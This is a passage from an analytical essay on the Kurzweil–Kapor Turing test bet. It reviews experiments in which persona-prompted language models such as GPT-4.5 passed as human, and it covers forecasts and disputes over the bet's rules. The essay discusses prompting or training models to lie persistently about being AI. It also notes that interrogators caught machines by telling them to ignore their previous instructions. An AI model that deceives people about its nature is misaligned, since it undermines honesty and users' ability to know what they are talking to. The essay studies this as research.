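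Kurzweil deserves less credit for the exact year. Supercomputers passed his estimate of the brain's computing power in 2013, and nothing in his argument explains why the software should take another 16 years. He expected that interval to depend on progress in understanding the brain, but the software was developed by other means. If a machine passes the test in 2029, he will have been right that abundant computing would make it possible within a few decades, but wrong about where the methods would come from and somewhat lucky about the date.

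### From Eugene Goostman to 2026

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil foresaw that people would claim too early that a machine had passed the Turing test. He expected knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself", to debunk these early claims. He wrote that there would be no single day on which machines passed, and that by the time most people agreed they had, machines would long since have crossed the threshold.

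In June 2014, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, objected that the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old boy whose first language was not English, which gave it an excuse for almost any mistake. He also thought a five-minute conversation was short enough to fool naive judges. When he asked it how many marbles were in a bowl of two after he added two more, it replied that it had forgotten. Kapor agreed that the bet was still on, answering "Not at all" when the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the chatbot had settled it.

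By 2024 Kurzweil's complaints about machines had changed. Wink's notes on the book list contextual memory, common sense and social interaction as AI's remaining weaknesses. They also include the point that a machine now has to play dumb to pass for a person, which a program like Goostman did not need to do.

In the March 2025 interview, Kurzweil said that some people thought language models could already pass the test. He had expected people to disbelieve such claims for about five years, and he thought that period had begun. He predicted that everyone would agree by 2029. He said that a machine would have to hide its speed and the breadth of its knowledge, and that it still needed a more consistent personality. He saw no reason to change his date and called it one of the more conservative predictions around.

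Kurzweil's position has changed noticeably since 2014. He no longer debunks early claims that a machine has passed, though he did not say that he had won. His new standard, universal agreement that models can pass, is looser than the one he agreed with Kapor. Such agreement would presumably persuade Kapor to concede, but the bet's rules require a session with judges.

In September 2026 the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported that Kurzweil stood by his decades-old forecast for 2029 (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*). Two months later, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said of putting language and purpose inside a machine, "that's already been done", though he was discussing whether people should merge with AI, not the bet.

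## How language models' results compare with the bet's terms

The 73% figure for GPT-4.5 comes from experiments that Jones and Bergen (2026) report in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site where researchers find paid participants. Each participant took four turns as the interrogator and four as the hidden person. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, in side-by-side conversations, for up to five minutes and then had to say which was the human. The 1,023 games were short, with a median of eight messages in each conversation.

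The persona prompt told a model to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen also tried a plainer prompt, which still told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. This prompt also included recent news and the instructions given to participants. For comparison, they tested the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If interrogators had failed to identify ELIZA as a machine, the experiment would have shown only that they weren't paying attention.

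The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. A score of 50% means interrogators did no better than guessing.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
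| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In both groups, GPT-4.5 beat real people by a statistically significant margin when given the persona prompt, but did not do significantly better than ELIZA when given the plain prompt.

In his argument about tacit knowledge, Kapor expected questions about human experience to expose a machine, but these were among the interrogators' least effective tactics. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate descriptions of being in love, or feeling the wind on one's face, because their training text contains so many. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few tried this, and those who did may simply have been more skilful.

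### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 more people from Prolific and conversations that lasted exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models passed again, meaning interrogators could not identify the person more often than chance.

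But the extra time may have helped the interrogators somewhat. LLaMa's score fell from 65% to 56%, with the same prompt as before and people from the same site, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, and among the 15-minute games, those with more messages were no easier to judge. Extending these results to the bet would be a guess, because each judge's interviews there last eight hours in total.

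This seems to be the longest published test of its kind with a recent model. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts in AI or psychology, to future work.

### Tests with other designs

Machines pass as human much more easily when judges cannot question them. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues had people read finished conversations of up to 30 messages and label each speaker as human or machine. They identified the machines correctly only 47% of the time. The team then ran a live version, in which a judge put up to 20 questions to a person and to GPT-3.5, and the judges were right every time. GPT-3.5 is weak by today's standards, so the contrast between the two designs is more useful than the perfect score. These results come from an early version of the study. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October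 2026 is far larger, with 1,916 human judges and 72,191 tests.

Zhang and colleagues also found that simple AI judges were better than people at telling human answers from machine ones. A machine can therefore leave statistical traces that a human reader misses. This would not help Kapor, because the bet's rules forbid judges from using a machine.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The model still met the pass mark they had registered in advance. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. However, 36 games are too few to reliably distinguish judges who are right 60% of the time from judges who are guessing.

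The bet's rules differ from these designs in nearly every respect:

| Test | Length | Judges and foils | Verdict | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bet | 2 hours with each candidate | The committee picks both; judges must not know the foils | Human or machine for each of four candidates, then a ranking | Two of three judges say human, and the median rank equals or beats that of two of three foils |
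| Jones and Bergen, first two experiments | Up to 5 minutes for two candidates at once | Students or Prolific workers in both roles | Which of two is human | Interrogators do no better than chance |
| Jones and Bergen, third experiment | 15 minutes for two candidates at once | Prolific workers in both roles | Which of two is human | Interrogators do no better than chance |
| Zhang and colleagues, live test | 1 to 20 questions | Participants assigned to roles at random | Which of two is human | Judges do no better than chance |

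### Why 73% does not fit the formula

The 0.73 result can't be used as *p* in the formula for the human determination test, because *p* is the chance that a judge calls the machine human. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had to choose one of two witnesses as the human, even if they thought both were human or both were machines. If every interrogator had believed both witnesses were human, and 73% had found the machine slightly more natural, *p* would be 100%. If they had all suspected that both were machines, *p* would be zero, and they could still have chosen the machine 73% of the time.

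Tests that ask for a yes or no about a single partner give a value for *p*. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats. Players who were talking to a bot recognised it 60% of the time, which makes *p* 0.4. Jones and Bergen cite another test in which people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77%. With these three values, the formula gives chances of 35%, 56% and 87% of convincing at least two of three judges. All three values come from casual judges who assessed one candidate at a time, so they show how sensitive the result is to *p* but are not much use as predictions.

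The 73% is more relevant to the rank order test, which is also a comparison, but beating one person is different from ranking well among three. The foils may also be stronger competition than the participants were. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, and the bet's foils are free to adopt a persona like that.

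### Friendly and aggressive judges

The committee's choice of judges may matter as much as the length of the interviews. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In friendly conversation, an ordinary person chats with the machine and either cannot tell it from a human or doesn't care to. In aggressive probing, an expert looks for what the machine lacks. Rapaport thinks language models have clearly succeeded with friendly judges but have so far failed with aggressive ones.

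Jones and Bergen's interrogators fall somewhere between the two kinds of judge. They knew that one witness was a machine and were trying to identify it, but they were laypeople with only a few minutes, and they made small talk in 61% of games. Kapor clearly had the aggressive kind of judge in mind.

An expert judge could still make a mistake that hurts Kapor. Rapaport's expert compares the machine with an ideally intelligent human, but a judge in the bet has to distinguish it from three actual people. Some of them may reason badly or contradict themselves, and an expert with high standards might rate them poorly too.

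There is little evidence on whether expertise helps judges. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who said they knew a lot about language models, or used chatbots often, were no more accurate than others, but few of them are likely to have been experts in Rapaport's sense. The students were better than the Prolific workers at spotting each machine. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, and they could quiz a fellow student about campus life. The bet's judges must be strangers to the foils, but judges and foils could all come from the same town or profession, which Kapor's member of the committee might want to request.

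Kurzweil's committee member could cite Turing in favour of ordinary judges. Turing wrote of an average interrogator in 1950, and Rapaport quotes him saying in 1952 that the jury "should not be expert about machines". Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, explains that Turing thought people who understand how a machine works are less inclined to see intelligence in it. Turing also wanted the test to register a change in what the public thought of machines.

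This is a respectable argument, because the committee has to follow Turing's 1950 paper on anything the rules don't cover. Kapor's side could reply that the rules do cover this, since they leave the choice to the committee's best judgment, and that the average interrogator is part of Turing's forecast, not of the game itself.

### Did Turing mean anyone to hold the test?

Gonçalves argues that the imitation game was a thought experiment. Turing spent about three pages of his paper proposing it and more than 18 on objections and learning machines, and he kept changing its conditions to suit the point he was making. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took it as a definition of what AI should achieve and never thought of running it. Gonçalves traces the practical contests to Joseph Weizenbaum, who described his program ELIZA as a form of Turing's test.

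One difficulty with this reading is that Turing wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes this to mean building a machine that learns to converse like a person. That is possible, but the more natural meaning is that somebody would eventually play the game. Kapor and Kurzweil agreed to hold a real test, so their bet stands whatever Turing meant.

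Gonçalves also argues that Turing would have excluded any machine that engineers had built specifically to pass. He quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce a result fixed in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". Someone could object on these grounds to a persona prompt, or to extra training in how to seem human. The objection ought to fail, because under the bet's rules the computer is meant to seem as human as possible.

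### Too clever to be human

Kurzweil accepts that a machine must hide its superhuman abilities, and Jones and Bergen's results suggest that he is right. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who noticed that a witness lacked knowledge of something. A machine that shows it can discuss tax law, knot theory and Finnish grammar is likely to give itself away.

It is less obvious that such a machine deserves to lose. In the comments on *AGI When?*, a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, one trader recalled a suggestion that Kapor would betray the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory because the machine was not "dumb enough". The trader disagreed, arguing that Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to imitate a person precisely, and that being smart was never going to be enough.

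The rules support the trader's position, because the judges vote on whether each candidate is human and their reasons don't count. Kurzweil could argue that this defeats Turing's purpose and ask to change the rules, but he would need Kapor's agreement. Speed is easier to deal with, because the committee could specify a delay when it chooses the equipment, similar to the one Jones and Bergen used. They delayed each of the machine's messages according to its length and the length of the message before it.

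### Would anyone enter a machine that can lie?

A language model without suitable instructions would immediately fail the test by admitting that it is an AI. The same trader on Manifold argued that nobody will ever train a model to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, and that Kurzweil should therefore lose under the bet's literal terms.

A prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 pose as people, and Kurzweil would not need a company's cooperation, because anyone can download LLaMa and train it further. Nobody has shown that a prompt can keep a model posing as a person for two hours while a judge repeatedly tells it to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen note that developers could train a model to do this instead, which might be more reliable, but the bet's rules don't assign that work to anyone. If whoever calls the final session enters the most capable assistant on the market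 without that work, the machine could lose for reasons that have little to do with its ability.

A concession would avoid all of this. The trader imagined that Kurzweil might concede because no company had built a machine willing to deceive, or that Kapor might concede because he had come to believe that one could. Another trader thought a concession was the most likely way for the bet to end, though both were outsiders speculating. Kapor's essay ends with the hope of comparing notes with Kurzweil in 2029, which suggests that he expected them to discuss the result.

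### Official status and forecasts

In April 2026, the Long Bets page for the bet recorded no session, committee or winner, so the official procedure seems not to have begun.

Forecasts about the bet vary widely. The programmer Daniel Reeves runs the main Manifold market on whether an AI will pass the Long Bets version of the test by the end of 2029. It stood at 52% in November 2025 (*Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*) and 54% on 10 June 2026, with 985 traders (*Markets by Daniel Reeves*). A smaller Manifold market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, pays out only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner. It was at 60% in July 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, stood at 85% on 30 October 2025, with 525 forecasters.

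Other forecasts concern what machines will be able to do, regardless of how the bet turns out. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus (2022) put the first pass of a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test at 10 May 2029. *AGI When?* is a market on the year in which a system capable of passing such a test will exist, so it doesn't require anyone to hold the test. Its headline year was 2031 in April 2025 and 2046 in May 2026. The headline year is a weighted average that groups all years after 2048 together, so bets on distant years can change it a lot. When it was 2031, one trader added up the probabilities for individual years and found a 62% chance of such a system by the end of 2029.

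The two Metaculus forecasts are hard to reconcile. A central estimate of May 2029 for the adversarial test implies only slightly better than even odds before 2030, while the question on the bet itself stood at 85%. Perhaps forecasters thought the adversarial test was stricter. But an official win also requires someone to enter a suitable machine, and even a perfect mimic would fail a single trial almost half the time. The 85% makes sense mainly if one successful trial is enough, or if Kapor is likely to concede. Manifold's 54% seems more realistic for a win under the written rules, although that figure is six months old and the models have improved since.
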